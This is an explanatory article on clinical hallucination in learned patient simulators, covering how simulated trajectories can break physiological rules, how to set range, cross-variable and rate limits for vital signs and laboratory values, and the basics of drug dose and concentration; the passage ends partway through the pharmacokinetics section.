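# Clinical hallucination in medical world models: simulated patient trajectories that break physiological rules

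## What a medical world model is and when it hallucinates

A medical world model is a patient simulator learned from clinical data. Given a patient's current condition and a treatment, it predicts step by step how the condition will develop over the following hours, months or years. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. In that field, a world model is a learned simulation of the environment in which the program can practice its actions. This is appealing in medicine because consent and safety rule out trying treatments on people just to see what happens.

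These simulators sometimes generate a course of illness that no human body could follow, an error some researchers call clinical hallucination. A treatment can look good in simulation just because the simulated patient recovered in an impossible way, and someone may then choose that treatment for a real patient.

### From one hour to a whole trajectory

Suppose a patient lies in intensive care with septic shock, an infection so severe that the blood pressure has collapsed. At noon the mean arterial pressure is 55 mmHg, the heart rate is 118 beats per minute, and the blood lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen, is 4 mmol/L. Those values, together with the patient's history and current drugs, make up the *state*, written sₜ. The doctor is thinking of starting norepinephrine, a vasopressor, which is a drug that narrows the blood vessels and so raises the pressure. Starting it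 at a particular dose is the *action*, aₜ. The core of the simulator is its *transition model*,

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

which assigns a probability to every possible next state, given the present state and the action.

With steps of one hour, most of the probability for one o'clock might fall on pressures between 60 and 70 mmHg. The program draws one next state at random from this distribution, say a pressure of 65 and a heart rate of 112. It then applies the transition model again, with the drawn state in place of a measured one and the next planned dose as the action. Twelve such steps carry the patient to midnight. The result is a *rollout*, and its probability is the product of its steps:

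p(s₁, …, sₙ | s₀, a₀, …, aₙ₋₁) = p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × p(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁).

The model receives no real measurements after noon. A second run from the same start gives a different course, so a doctor comparing norepinephrine with a bag of fluid would look at many rollouts under each treatment.

*Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that works this way, built from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. It tracks 64 state variables and 25 types of event, and the program appends each sampled update to the patient's history before it queries the model again. The model conditions on that whole history, which helps it predict recovery. Among matched patients who all now needed support for one organ, 24-hour recovery differed by 6.7 percentage points between those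 whose support had just dropped from two organs and those whose support had just risen from none. The model predicted a gap of 6.4 points. Simpler models that used only the current level of support missed it.

Even a long medical history is an incomplete and biased record of the patient. Doctors order a blood test because they suspect something, so the record reflects their suspicions as well as the patient's condition. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong et al., 2026) cites a study of 272 common laboratory tests in which the mere presence of an order was significantly associated with survival for 86% of the tests.

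The feedback loop also lets errors accumulate. A slightly wrong state at one o'clock becomes the starting point for two o'clock, and after enough steps the model may be extrapolating from a patient unlike any in its training data. *Medical World Model* (2026), a perspective article on the field, warns that a small bias in the transition model can grow into a large divergence from reality over a clinically relevant period. Li and colleagues saw such discrepancies build up gradually as their rollouts grew longer.

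### What the simulators simulate

Existing systems differ mainly in what they simulate. Tumour-image simulators such as MeWM produce the scan that might follow a candidate treatment. Health-record simulators such as *EHRWorld* (2026) produce the later course of a patient's clinical record. Intensive-care simulators work with vital signs, laboratory values and organ support over shorter timescales. The one in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) lets a language model query simulated responses to candidate treatments for sepsis. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Medical world models* that a simulated scan can look right without being clinically valid, and that a simulated record reflects coding habits, access to care and clinicians' behaviour as well as the disease.

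A risk score is simpler than a world model. It maps a patient's data to the probability of one outcome, such as death within 30 days. It does not predict a next state that could be fed back in, and changing the treatment in its inputs does not simulate that treatment. A hand-written physiological simulator does produce whole trajectories. The UVA/PADOVA simulator of type 1 diabetes, for example, uses equations that explicitly encode the biology of glucose and insulin. Such equations can guarantee that the simulated quantities balance. A purely learned model has only the regularities it picked up from its data, without that guarantee, so hallucination is a concern for it in a way that it is not for well-built equations.

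Researchers do not yet agree on what counts as a medical world model. *Medical World Model* applies the term only to systems that accept treatments as inputs, whereas Fan and colleagues treat this as a higher level of capability that some medical world models lack. Even with this broader definition, they found only 14 qualifying studies among 1,455 records. In *Beyond Generative AI*, Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub (2025) ranked the systems they reviewed on four levels: predicting over time, predicting under a given action, comparing alternative actions, and planning. Most reached only the first or second level.

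### Hallucination as broken physiology

The definition of clinical hallucination used here comes from Chen and Zhu (2026), *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, a survey mostly about simulators for robots, driving and video. Chen and Zhu distinguish two kinds of error. A perceptual hallucination is a visual flaw, such as blurred textures or lighting that changes between frames. A dynamical hallucination is an event that breaks a law of nature, such as a glass shattering before anything hits it, though the picture may look perfect. They regard perceptual errors as merely aesthetic and dynamical errors as a fundamental failure of the model.

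Chen and Zhu argue that in medicine, hallucination "shifts from the kinematic to the physiological". The laws of motion are little help in judging whether a simulated patient is realistic, so other rules have to provide the check that gravity provides for a simulated robot. Chen and Zhu name four families of such rules, which the table applies to the patient with septic shock.

| Rule family | What it restricts | Example | Could a living patient break it? |
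|---|---|---|---|
| Viability ranges | How far a vital sign or laboratory value can go | Oxygen saturation stays at or below 100% | No, if the limit is physical or wide enough |
| Drug rules | How a dose becomes a concentration, and a concentration an effect | The body never holds more of an antibiotic than the nurses have given | No for conservation of mass; yes for the usual response to a given concentration |
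| Progression priors | The usual speed and order of a disease | Septic shock seldom resolves within an hour | Yes, rarely |
| Causal asymmetries | The direction of influence between treatment and outcome | A dose at two o'clock cannot change the pressure at one | No for order in time; yes for the expected direction of an effect |

The last column is not in Chen and Zhu, who present all four families as limits that rule out impossible trajectories. That is too strong for progression priors. Their definition of a clinical hallucination is also too narrow. They define it as a trajectory that "violates homeostatic bounds", the limits within which the body regulates itself, but their example, a tumour that shrinks without treatment, breaks no such bound and only contradicts an expectation about how tumours behave. To include this example, a clinical hallucination has to be defined more broadly,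 as a generated trajectory that breaks the rules of physiology, pharmacology or disease progression.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) classifies hallucinations differently. It uses "perceptual" for an error that occurs before the simulation begins, when the model encodes an unfamiliar maze and reconstructs it with the walls of another one. It also adds a category for rollouts that look plausible but ignore the action. The medical equivalent would be a simulator that predicts the same trajectory for the septic patient with or without norepinephrine.

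This use of "hallucination" differs from its use for language models. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. In summarisation it came to cover anything the source document does not support, even if it happens to be true. It later widened to factual error in general. In each case the text can be checked against a document, a database or the known facts. A simulated future cannot be checked this way when the doctor needs it. At noon nobody knows what the patient's blood pressure will be at midnight, and if the doctor chooses norepinephrine, nobody will ever observe what would have happened with fluid alone. That leaves checking the simulation against physiological rules that every possible outcome must obey.

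Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose a general definition of hallucination that compares output with a "reference world model", which consists of possible states, possible histories and rules about which combinations are admissible. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and a single false claim makes the output a hallucination. For a patient simulator, physiology would rule out some claims as false and leave most of the others unknown.

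### Impossible, improbable, and plausible but wrong

An *impossible* trajectory breaks a hard rule, a constraint that holds for every living patient. If the septic patient's simulated oxygen saturation reaches 104%, or the simulated body contains more antibiotic than the patient has received, the trajectory is wrong, and no further evidence is needed.

An *improbable* trajectory contradicts a prior, which is a statement of how likely a course is. Suppose the patient's blood pressure returns to normal within an hour, the norepinephrine is stopped, and the patient walks out of intensive care that afternoon. One such rollout doesn't prove an error, because unusual patients exist and a good simulator should occasionally produce one. The error shows in how often events occur across many rollouts. Li and colleagues ran 16 rollouts of 14 days for each of 670 patients, and the average simulated stay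 was close to the real one (2.92 days against 2.80). Any one of the simulated courses with breathing support could have been real, but breathing support began in 44.2% of the simulated courses and only 29.7% of the real ones.

A *plausible but wrong* trajectory breaks no rule but differs from what would happen. Suppose the simulator starts norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, and the pressure drifts down from 55 to 50. Every value is survivable, and patients do sometimes deteriorate on the drug. But if the simulator predicts a fall because of the drug, it has the effect backwards. It could easily have learned this from the records, where clinicians give norepinephrine to patients whose pressure is low and not recovering. This is confounding, a distortion that arises when the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome.

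*TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an intensive-care simulator on the records of 127,332 patients and tested it on 19 clinical outcomes, where it matched the best of 144 conventional prediction models. The records it generated also closely resembled real ones. The researchers then added treatments to patients' records and measured how the simulated futures changed, using controls they had fixed in advance. Encouragingly, the simulator reproduced the side effects of drugs, and an inert drug barely changed its forecasts. But for the values a treatment is supposed to correct, a treatment with the opposite effect shifted the forecast in the same way as the right one. This would be expected if the model had learned to associate the treatment order itself with illness. A checker that looked only for broken physiological rules could have passed these forecasts.

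Under the definition above, a trajectory of this last kind is not a clinical hallucination, but it may well be the worst of the three for choosing treatments, because nothing in the trajectory reveals the error. The problem also affects more than one system. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026), which introduces the HealthFormer simulator, states that the simulator's predictions are associational rather than causal.

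### The admissible set

Hard rules lend themselves to a precise statement. Write each rule as a function g that is zero or negative when the rule holds and positive when it fails. For the ceiling on oxygen saturation, g is the saturation minus 100. The *admissible set* is then the set of all trajectories that satisfy every declared hard rule at every step:

A = { trajectories for which gⱼ ≤ 0 for every rule j at every step t }.

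The condition must hold at every step, so even rare failures exclude many rollouts. If one step in a hundred breaks some rule, and the failures are independent, 38% of two-day rollouts with hourly steps fall outside the set.

Han, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) write their constraints in this form in *Admissible Diffusion for Multimodal Interventional Trajectories*, and call them "declared". *MEND* (2026), which concerns world models in general, sets a higher standard, that every predicted state must be one the environment's true dynamics allow. This standard works where someone can specify the environment, as in a maze with walls. Nobody knows a patient's true dynamics, so the clinical version has to rely on the rules people have thought to write down, and the admissible set will include many futures that the body would never produce.

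People can also declare too many hard rules. Han and colleagues note that investigators choose toxicity thresholds, and that exceeding one is physically possible. Treating such a threshold as a hard rule about the patient's state could do real damage, because the simulator could not then show an overdose.

To be trustworthy, a simulation must satisfy the physiological rules that have no exceptions. A trajectory that breaks such a rule cannot be any patient's future, so giving it any probability reduces the probability left for futures that could happen, and any average over the rollouts includes patients who could not exist.

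Obeying physiological rules is not sufficient, because the rules restrict which trajectories may appear but not how often they appear or which treatment leads to which. A program that repeated a patient's noon vital signs indefinitely would pass every range check. A model's trajectories can even become more realistic while its estimates of treatment effects get worse. In an experiment on simulated tumours, where the true answer was known, Han and colleagues gave their model an estimate of how much drug remained in the body. Depending on the clearance rate they assumed, the error in predicted tumour volume fell from 0.62 to as little as 0.48. Over the same range of rates, the predicted benefit of a higher dose shrank from 96% of its true size to 80%.

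*Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) extends this point with a mathematical example. Treatments A and B each leave a patient in one of three intermediate states with equal probability, and the risk of a bad outcome is one half from every state. Two simulators can match on all of these figures and still differ in how many patients would do badly under A but well under B. In one simulator the number is zero, because the same patients do badly under both treatments. In the other it is a third of all patients, offset by another third who do badly only under B. Under either treatment, one simulator produces any given trajectory just as often as the other does, so no rule about single trajectories could distinguish them.

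## Setting limits for vital signs and laboratory values

A program that checks simulated trajectories against hard rules needs numerical limits. Chen and Zhu name blood pressure and oxygen saturation as quantities with "physiological viability ranges", but someone still has to decide where each range ends. This is difficult because medicine has several kinds of range for the same quantity, and doctors designed most of them for other purposes.

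### Feedback around a set point

The body holds many internal quantities near a target, or *set point*, by feedback. Physiologists call this homeostasis. When arterial pressure falls, for example, stretch sensors in the large arteries of the neck and chest send fewer signals to the brainstem. The brainstem responds by speeding up the heart and narrowing the blood vessels, which pushes the pressure back up. A crude model of this is

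xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + k(x* − xₜ) + d,

where x* is the set point, k is the share of the gap that the body closes in each step, and d is a steady disturbance, such as the widening of blood vessels in sepsis. The value stops moving when the correction equals the disturbance, which happens at x* + d/k. With a set point of 90 mmHg, a disturbance of −10 per step and k = 0.5, the pressure settles at 70. If illness halves k, it settles at 50.

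Homeostasis explains why vital signs and laboratory values cluster, but it doesn't supply a single natural boundary. The feedback can be working while the patient is far from normal. The set point can also move, as in fever, and the correction can reach its limit, because the heart has a maximum rate.

### Four nested ranges

The narrowest range in common use is the *reference interval*, which covers the central 95% of results from healthy people (Tyler, Du and colleagues, 2018, *Assessment of Intensive Care Unit Laboratory Values That Differ From Reference Ranges*). The *critical-value range* is wider, and the laboratory phones the ward at once when a result falls outside it. The *survivable range* runs between the lowest and highest values that doctors have measured in people who lived. The *physically possible range* contains every value that physics and chemistry allow.

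| Quantity | Reference interval | Critical-value range | Survivable range | Physically possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 3.5–5.0 | 2.5–6.5 | About 1.2–14 | Above 0; the fluid inside cells, the body's main store, holds about 150 |
| Arterial blood pH | 7.35–7.45 | 7.20–7.60 | About 6.4–7.8 | No simple limit, but it must agree with bicarbonate and carbon dioxide |
| Fasting glucose (mmol/L) | 3.9–5.5 | 2.5–25 | Below 1 to about 147 | 0 or above |
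| Core temperature (°C) | 36–37.5 | 32–41 | 11.8–46.5 | Above about −0.5, where blood freezes |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 70–100 | 65–140 | About 10 for minutes, about 390 for seconds | 0 or above |

The critical values are typical figures, because hospitals set their own. Laboratories do not report temperature or blood pressure, so in those two rows the column gives the levels at which doctors usually act urgently.

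Most of the survivable extremes come from single cases. In 2014 a two-year-old boy in Poland survived a core temperature of 11.8 °C after a winter night outdoors, and in 1980 a man with heatstroke in Atlanta survived 46.5 °C. One patient with severe lactic acidosis and hypothermia recovered from a pH of 6.38. An American man survived a glucose of 2,656 mg/dL (about 147 mmol/L), roughly 27 times the upper reference limit. The highest blood pressure in the table comes from a healthy man in a 1985 experiment on bodybuilders, whose pressure passed 480/350 mmHg during a leg press.

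These figures come from cases recorded so far, so a new survivor could widen them. They also depend on how long the value lasts. Mean pressure drops to around 10 mmHg during a cardiac arrest, and some patients are resuscitated, but nobody survives at that pressure for twelve hours. A checker that tests each hourly step separately would accept twelve such steps in a row, so a useful limit has to restrict duration as well as level.

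A simulator must also be able to show patients dying. If a patient's simulated potassium climbs to 16 mmol/L, the rise may be a reasonable prediction for untreated kidney failure, but it would be an error for the patient to then live another week. This is a reason to raise an alarm when a value leaves the survivable range, and to reserve hard rules for values that are physically impossible.

### Why the reference interval cannot define impossibility

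A reference interval is defined to include 95% of healthy people, so 5% fall outside it on any one test. If a healthy person takes 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one "abnormal" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real tests are correlated, which changes the figure, but a checker that used reference intervals as hard limits would still reject a large share of healthy people.

Using reference intervals as limits would reject nearly everyone in intensive care. Tyler and colleagues measured how much the worst first-day results of 38,605 adult intensive-care patients overlapped with the reference distribution, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.81 for the highest sodium but only 0.33 for the lowest haemoglobin and 0.09 for the highest glucose. Using the worst result of the day exaggerates the difference, but even among the survivors who left intensive care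 soonest, the median peak glucose was 156 mg/dL (8.7 mmol/L), well above the fasting reference interval.

reprodICU's *CLINICALLY PLAUSIBLE VALUES*, a reference page from an intensive-care data project, puts the distinction briefly: "Plausible does not imply non-pathological." The distinction matters for treatment planning. A simulator that kept returning its patients to the reference interval would in effect be curing them, and whatever treatment they happened to be receiving would look good.

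### Rules that join variables

Wide limits on single values let through combinations that no body could produce. Systolic pressure is the peak of the pressure wave during a heartbeat, diastolic pressure is its lowest point, and mean pressure is its average over time. It follows that

systolic ≥ mean ≥ diastolic.

A simulated patient with a systolic blood pressure of 90 mmHg, a mean of 95 mmHg and a diastolic of 60 mmHg passes any sensible range check on each value, even though mean pressure cannot be higher than systolic pressure.

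The rule that mean pressure lies between diastolic and systolic pressure is exact only when all three values describe the same pressure wave. *InterGenEHR+* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient record generator that keeps two separate mean pressures, one from an inflatable cuff and one from a line inside an artery. The two methods can disagree by several mmHg, so a mean from the line may exceed a systolic pressure from the cuff even if no one made a mistake.

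Blood chemistry supplies a less obvious rule. The acidity of blood depends on the balance between bicarbonate (HCO₃), which neutralises acid and which the kidneys regulate, and dissolved carbon dioxide, which forms acid and which the lungs remove. The Henderson-Hasselbalch equation describes the balance:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(HCO₃ / (0.03 × pCO₂)).

Here bicarbonate is in mmol/L and pCO₂, the pressure of carbon dioxide in the blood, is in mmHg. The factor 0.03 converts that pressure into a concentration, and 6.1 is a constant of the chemical reaction at body temperature.

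Suppose a rollout produces a patient with a pH of 7.40, a bicarbonate of 10 mmol/L and a pCO₂ of 40 mmHg. These values cannot occur together, although each is plausible alone. The pH and pCO₂ are normal, and patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up for lack of insulin, often have a bicarbonate this low and survive. The dissolved carbon dioxide is 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 mmol/L, so the bicarbonate and pCO₂ imply a pH of 6.1 + log₁₀(10 / 1.2) = 7.02, which is life-threatening.

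The equation shows that the three numbers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Changing any one of them would make them consistent, but each change would imply a very different patient condition.

| Value changed | pH | HCO₃ (mmol/L) | pCO₂ (mmHg) | Resulting patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pH | 7.02 | 10 | 40 | Severe acidosis, with no increase in breathing to offset it |
| pCO₂ | 7.40 | 10 | 17 | The same loss of bicarbonate, masked by very heavy breathing |
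| HCO₃ | 7.40 | 24 | 40 | Normal acid-base balance |

Published ranges for individual values can allow physiologically implausible combinations. Yang and colleagues list plausible ranges of 5 to 50 for bicarbonate, 10 to 150 for pCO₂ and 6.6 to 7.8 for pH. A bicarbonate of 50 with a pCO₂ of 10 satisfies the first two ranges but implies a pH of 8.32, and a bicarbonate of 5 with a pCO₂ of 150 implies a pH of 6.15. The researchers therefore use the Henderson-Hasselbalch equation as a separate check, along with equations for oxygen saturation and base excess, another measure of acid-base balance.

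Real records do not satisfy the equation exactly either. In data from 874 patients, Yang and colleagues found that the recorded pH differed from the calculated pH by 0.083 on average. They attribute such discrepancies to sensor artefacts, recording delays and data processing. Their own processing probably contributed, because they took the median of each variable over four-hour windows and filled gaps with the last known value. The pH in a record may therefore come from a different blood sample than the bicarbonate.

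A usable rule needs a tolerance. If the errors followed a bell curve around zero with the average size that Yang and colleagues report, a tolerance of 0.1 would reject about a third of the real records, while a tolerance of 0.3 would reject fewer than one in 200. The patient above is off by 0.38 and fails both. A mismatch is harder to justify in a simulator that outputs the three values for the same instant than in a hospital database, so a stricter tolerance seems reasonable for the simulator, provided it did not learn the mismatch from its training data.

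The oxygen equation, which predicts saturation from the pressure of oxygen in the blood, is less exact in principle. At a pressure of 60 mmHg, it predicts a saturation of about 91%. But the true relation also depends on temperature, acidity and carbon monoxide, so a feverish, acidotic patient's saturation can differ from the prediction even when the data are correct. Anyone who finds a large difference should check those other variables before calling it impossible.

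### Limits on change and on compensation

A trajectory can satisfy every rule at each step and still change too fast between steps. Conservation laws give the firmest limits on how fast values can change. A resting adult of 70 kg produces about 90 watts of heat, and warming that body by 1 °C takes roughly 245 kilojoules, so even if no heat escaped, the temperature would rise by only about 1.3 °C in an hour. A simulated patient who lies still and warms by 4 °C in that time must be getting extra heat, perhaps from shivering or from malignant hyperthermia, a rare reaction to some anaesthetics in which the muscles overheat the body within minutes. The hard rule is therefore that the heat must have a source, and the 1.3 °C figure holds only for a patient at rest with no extra source.

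How fast a value can change also differs between variables. Blood pressure can collapse in seconds, but creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear, takes a day or more to climb even after the kidneys stop working. A single rule such as "no value may change by more than 20% in an hour" would be too strict for blood pressure and too lax for creatinine.

Limits derived from data also depend on how the data were processed. Yang and colleagues' records use four-hour windows that advance one hour at a time, so neighbouring values share three hours of measurements, which smooths out sudden changes. A limit fitted to those records could reject a real cardiac arrest when applied to raw hourly values.

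Some familiar limits on how fast a value should change describe safe treatment rather than what is physiologically possible. Doctors correcting chronically low sodium usually try not to raise it by more than 8 to 10 mmol/L in a day, because a faster rise can damage the brain. Sodium can rise faster than that, so this limit, like a drug's toxicity threshold, should not be a hard rule.

Compensation rules describe how one part of the body responds to trouble in another. When acid builds up and bicarbonate falls, the patient breathes harder and blows off carbon dioxide. Doctors estimate the expected result with Winters' formula:

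expected pCO₂ = 1.5 × HCO₃ + 8, give or take 2 mmHg.

For a bicarbonate of 10, this gives a pCO₂ of 23 mmHg and a pH of about 7.26. Neither acidotic patient in the table above fits. The one with a pCO₂ of 40 is chemically consistent but is not breathing harder, which happens when a patient is exhausted, heavily sedated or on a ventilator set too slow. The one with a pCO₂ of 17 is breathing more than the acidosis explains, which suggests a second problem, such as aspirin poisoning. Both patients could exist, so the formula is only a prior, and a departure from it should have a cause elsewhere in the simulated state. Full respiratory compensation can take 12 to 24 hours, so a checker that required full compensation in the first hour would reject correct trajectories.

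Heart rate after blood loss works similarly. On the usual textbook scale, losing up to 15% of the blood volume barely changes the heart rate, losing 15 to 30% pushes it above 100 beats per minute, and losing more than 40% pushes it above 140 while blood pressure falls. A simulated adult who loses two litres and keeps a heart rate of 70 should therefore be checked, even though 70 is a normal heart rate. But beta-blockers, which slow the heart, or a pacemaker can hide the response, and some patients' hearts even slow down after severe bleeding. A program that forced every bleeding patient to follow the scale could not simulate these patients.

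### Patients and machines that change the limits

The figures so far are for adults whose heart, lungs and kidneys work without machine support. A mean arterial pressure of 30 mmHg means severe shock in an adult but can be close to normal in a very premature baby. A newborn's heart often beats 140 times a minute at rest. Even limits adjusted for age may not suit an individual child. Carlin, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Individual Physiologically Acceptable States for Discharge*, averaged each child's heart rate and blood pressure over the period between doctors declaring the child fit to leave intensive care and the child leaving. They used these averages to estimate what was acceptable for that child, and compared them with the standard norms for age.

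Pregnancy and chronic lung disease shift acid-base values in opposite directions. Pregnant women breathe more deeply, and late in pregnancy their pCO₂ is typically near 30 mmHg and their bicarbonate near 20. Someone with severe chronic lung disease may live for years with a pCO₂ of 60 and a bicarbonate of 34. A checker with ordinary adult limits would flag all four numbers. Yet the Henderson-Hasselbalch equation gives a pH of 7.45 for the pregnant woman and 7.38 for the patient with lung disease, both close to normal. The joint rule works for both patients without adjustment, which makes it more useful than a range on pCO₂ alone.

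Machines can override the body's feedback altogether. Dialysis removes potassium within hours from a patient whose kidneys cannot remove any. During heart surgery, a heart-lung machine may pump blood in a steady stream while the heart is still, so the heart rate is zero and the systolic, mean and diastolic pressures are equal. The rule about the three pressures still holds because it allows equal values. Surgeons sometimes also cool the patient below 20 °C.

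Yang and colleagues studied patients on a related machine that adds oxygen to the blood and removes carbon dioxide outside the body. Such a patient can have a normal pCO₂ while hardly breathing, so the range table allows a spontaneous breathing rate of zero. Winters' formula is of little use for this patient because the staff set the pCO₂ by adjusting the machine.

A checker can apply these exceptions only if the simulated state includes the machine, and that information is often missing. *MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) converts raw intensive-care records into hourly data for machine learning. Its standard output shows when a patient received ventilation, drugs to support blood pressure, or fluids. It does not include dialysis or heart-lung machines, although users can extend the list of treatments. In the standard output, a dialysis patient's potassium would drop sharply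 with no recorded cause. A model trained on this data might then reproduce such drops in patients who are not on dialysis, and a checker using the same variables could not distinguish the two situations.

### Where usable limits come from

Few developers of medical simulators set limits from scratch. MIMIC-Extract uses a table of limits from an earlier open-source project, whose developers consulted clinical experts to create it. The program treats values beyond the table's outer limits as missing and replaces values between the outer and inner limits with the nearest "physiologically valid" value. Wang and colleagues report that the program removed 5,402 measurements (0.008%) and replaced 35,251 (0.05%).

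Those totals are small, but the rates differ widely between variables. The program corrected about one systolic pressure in a million, while nearly 7% of peak inspiratory pressures, a ventilator measurement, fell below the lower threshold. Many variables have no limits. For example, the data record the same substance as both "lactate" and "lactic acid", and only "lactate" has a range. If developers clean a simulator's training data with one table and then check its output against the same table, it will tend to pass even if the table is wrong, because the training data contained no values outside the limits.

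Published limits vary widely. For a study of bloodstream infection, *Development and application of an early prediction model* accepts temperatures of 32 to 42 °C and heart rates of 30 to 190. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* sets outer limits of 0 to 14 mmol/L for potassium and 85 to 200 for sodium. *A clustering approach for detecting implausible observation values in electronic health records* uses 0 to 30 for potassium and 0 to 580 for sodium. This upper limit for sodium is too loose, since it exceeds the concentration in seawater, which is about 480 mmol/L. The same table's upper limit for glucose, 1,000 mg/dL, is too strict, because some patients in a diabetic crisis exceed it and survive.

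Health-data quality frameworks are another source of limits, with many range checks to borrow. *A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework* (Kahn and colleagues, 2016) brought together the terms that different groups used for checking medical records. It separates conformance (whether data have the right format), completeness (whether they are present) and plausibility (whether they are believable). "Atemporal" plausibility checks, such as a range for potassium, ignore the order of events. *A Comparison of Data Quality Assessment Checks in Six Data Sharing Networks* sorted 11,026 checks from six organisations into these categories, and 49.6% fell under atemporal plausibility.

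Existing limits can be wrong. The Data Quality Dashboard, a free tool from the research collaboration OHDSI, applies the Kahn framework to hospital databases. In *Data Quality Dashboard, Control files and Thresholds*, Tajanen, a user at a university hospital, described a check that rejected all the hospital's calcium results. The tool required at least 7 mmol/L, whereas the normal range is 2.15 to 2.7 mmol/L. A minimum of 7 would make sense in mg/dL, so the limit probably had the wrong unit. For other tests, between 5.5% and 50% of the hospital's records fell outside the limits. Tajanen could see nothing wrong with these records and wondered whether they were flagged because the hospital treats many seriously ill patients. One of the tool's developers replied that physicians had supplied the limits, and acknowledged some mismatches between values and units.

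OHDSI later removed most of the limits for measurements in version 2.0.0, because users reported that many ranges excluded plausible values. The developers planned to restore the limits once they were confident that they would catch only real errors, but the release notes up to version 2.8.9, from 2026, don't mention restoring them. The documentation for OHDSI's check on high values now lists dates and drug supplies, but no laboratory results. A universal table of hard limits for simulated patients could also exclude plausible values.

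The dashboard's pass criterion is also too lenient for a simulator. Blacketer (2026) explains in *Failure Thresholds and How to Change Them* that each of the dashboard's more than 3,300 potential checks passes if the share of failing records stays below a chosen threshold. The default for the check on high values is 1%. Tolerating some failures suits a database, where a researcher can leave out a few bad records, but in a rollout one impossible value becomes the input to the next step.

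### Limits that depend on the disease

The limits can depend on the diagnosis instead of being the same for every patient. *Patient-Zero* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates fictional patients from medical knowledge, without using real records, and accepts a patient only if the record satisfies eight groups of constraints. Some groups check single facts, such as whether the height or heart rate is physically possible and whether the patient's age and anatomy fit the diagnosis. Others concern the disease itself, including its required symptoms and the conditions that cannot accompany it. A temporal group requires symptoms to precede diagnosis and treatment to precede response. A cross-variable group checks, for example, that body mass index agrees with height and weight, and that a description of anaemia agrees with the haemoglobin.

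The physiological group addresses the weakness of reference intervals by allowing abnormal laboratory values that a disease should produce. Each value must fall within an interval for that disease at that severity, and the program draws a new one if it doesn't. A potassium of 6.8 mmol/L could then pass in a patient with kidney failure and fail in a patient with migraine, even though both patients could survive it.

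This catches errors that no general range could, but it also treats typical values as required. Some elderly patients with severe pneumonia have a normal white blood cell count. If the interval for severe pneumonia starts above normal, the program will replace such patients with more typical ones, leaving a population of textbook cases. In a simulator, these intervals would work better as priors across many rollouts than as grounds for rejecting a single one.

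Lai and colleagues use fixed calculations for arithmetic, ranges and the order of events, and a language model for relations that are hard to write as formulas. They acknowledge that the language model can miss numerical trends and subtle dependencies in time. It once wrongly flagged a contradiction between a patient's report of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and a record that ruled out congenital valve disease, although people can acquire the condition later in life. The temporal rules cover the order of events but not the speed of change, so a simulator that runs hour by hour would also need the rate limits described above.

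The table compares what these choices accept and reject when applied to simulated patients.

| Choice of limit | Lets through | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reference interval | Normal-looking values in a patient who should be ill | Most intensive-care patients and many healthy people |
| Narrow range, as in *Development and application of an early prediction model* | Contradictions between variables | Deep hypothermia; very fast heart rhythms |
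| Moderate range, as in *InterGenEHR+* | Bicarbonate and pCO₂ that imply a pH of 8.32 | The survivor with a pH of 6.38 |
| Very wide range, as in *A clustering approach* | A sodium above that of seawater | A glucose above 1,000 mg/dL |
| Interval by disease and severity, as in *Patient-Zero* | Typical values that change too fast | Atypical patients |
| Henderson-Hasselbalch equation with a tolerance | Consistent values that no patient has survived | Values from blood samples taken at different times |

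Wrong rejections do more harm in a simulator than in a database. A data pipeline that discards a real potassium of 9 mmol/L loses one measurement, but a simulator that cannot produce that value omits the dangerous outcome from every rollout, making a drug that sometimes causes it look safer than it is. For requests typed by clinicians, Yang and colleagues' program sensibly flags out-of-range values and prompts the clinician to confirm or correct them. Clinicians cannot review each of the thousands of trajectories a simulator generates, but the simulator can keep the unusual ones, record which limits they crossed, and automatically reject only those that break identities or are physically impossible.

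## Writing rules for drug dose, concentration and effect

Rules about drugs can be stricter than limits on vital signs, because hospital staff know roughly which drugs and doses the patient received and when. *Pharmacokinetics* describes how the body absorbs, distributes and removes a drug. *Pharmacodynamics* describes the drug's effects on the body at a given concentration. A checker needs both to test whether a simulated patient could have responded to a treatment as the rollout shows.

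### From dose to concentration

The simplest pharmacokinetic model treats the body as one well-stirred tank. A dose injected into a vein mixes at once through a volume V, so the starting concentration is dose/V. V is a calculated figure rather than a real quantity of fluid, and it can exceed the volume of the whole body if the drug collects in the tissues.

*Clearance* is the volume of blood that the body frees of the drug each hour. At a concentration C, the body therefore removes clearance × C milligrams per hour. Since the amount in the body is V × C,

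V × dC/dt = −clearance × C.

Dividing by V gives dC/dt = −kC, where k = clearance/V. The body removes a constant fraction of the remaining drug per unit of time, so the concentration decays exponentially:

C(t) = (dose/V) × e^(−kt).

The concentration halves each time kt grows by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), so the half-life is 0.693/k.

Suppose a patient receives 500 mg of a drug with a volume of distribution of 50 L and a clearance of 5 L/h. The concentration starts at 10 mg/L, the elimination rate constant k is 0.1 per hour, and the half-life is 6.9 hours. After 12 hours the concentration should be 10 × e^(−1.2), or 3.0 mg/L.

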